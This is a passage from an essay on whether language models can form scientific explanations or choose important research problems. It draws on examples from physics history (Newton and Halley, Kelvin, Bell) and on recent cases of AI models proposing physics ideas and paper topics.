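Two studies are a very small sample, and models improved quickly between July and October. The difference may also come from how the work was judged. An agent working towards a measured goal can tell from each experiment whether it is getting closer, while an agent producing a study that other researchers will accept has to anticipate their objections without a score along the way. If this explains the difference, models are weakest where Raju and Sous say they are, but neither experiment was designed to test that explanation.

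### Two claims that critics tend to combine

A sceptic may say that language models can't form explanations, or that nobody has yet seen one choose an important problem and solve it. Physics results from 2026 support the second claim but give much less support to the first, because people can explain something without having chosen the problem.

In 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley asked Isaac Newton what path a planet would follow if the Sun's pull weakened with the square of the distance. Newton's answer grew into the *Principia*, the book that explained the motions of the planets. Nobody thinks less of the explanation because Halley asked the question. In 1900 Lord Kelvin showed excellent taste in picking out two problems that turned out to lead to relativity and quantum theory, but he solved neither of them.

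Deutsch would probably answer that Newton could have refused Halley's question. On his view, a mind that can't refuse a problem isn't really thinking about it. That argument is about what kind of thing a model is, and it leaves open whether a model that can't refuse could find Newton's answer if given Halley's question.

Some evidence suggests that models propose explanatory ideas, though not yet good ones. In December 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published his paper based on an original idea from GPT-5. Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim's verdict that AI was now "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers". A Popperian would worry less that the idea was wrong than that the model, Hsu and the journal's reviewers all missed the mistake, leaving Oppenheim to point it out.

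The second claim is true partly because hardly anyone has given a model the chance. Companies and scientists pay for the computing, so they decide what to use it for. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems that people had already stated. Sky News Arabia describes one of the few exceptions, in which a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics and let them choose a topic and write a paper together. The models produced a draft within hours, which a person then needed weeks to check.

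Judging whether a problem was well chosen takes longer than checking the calculations. In 1964 John Bell asked whether any theory in which distant objects can't influence each other instantly could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. He proved that, given some natural assumptions, none could. Few physicists took much notice for years, but the experiments that grew out of his question won a Nobel Prize in 2022. A panel rating research topics in 1964 would probably have given his a low score.
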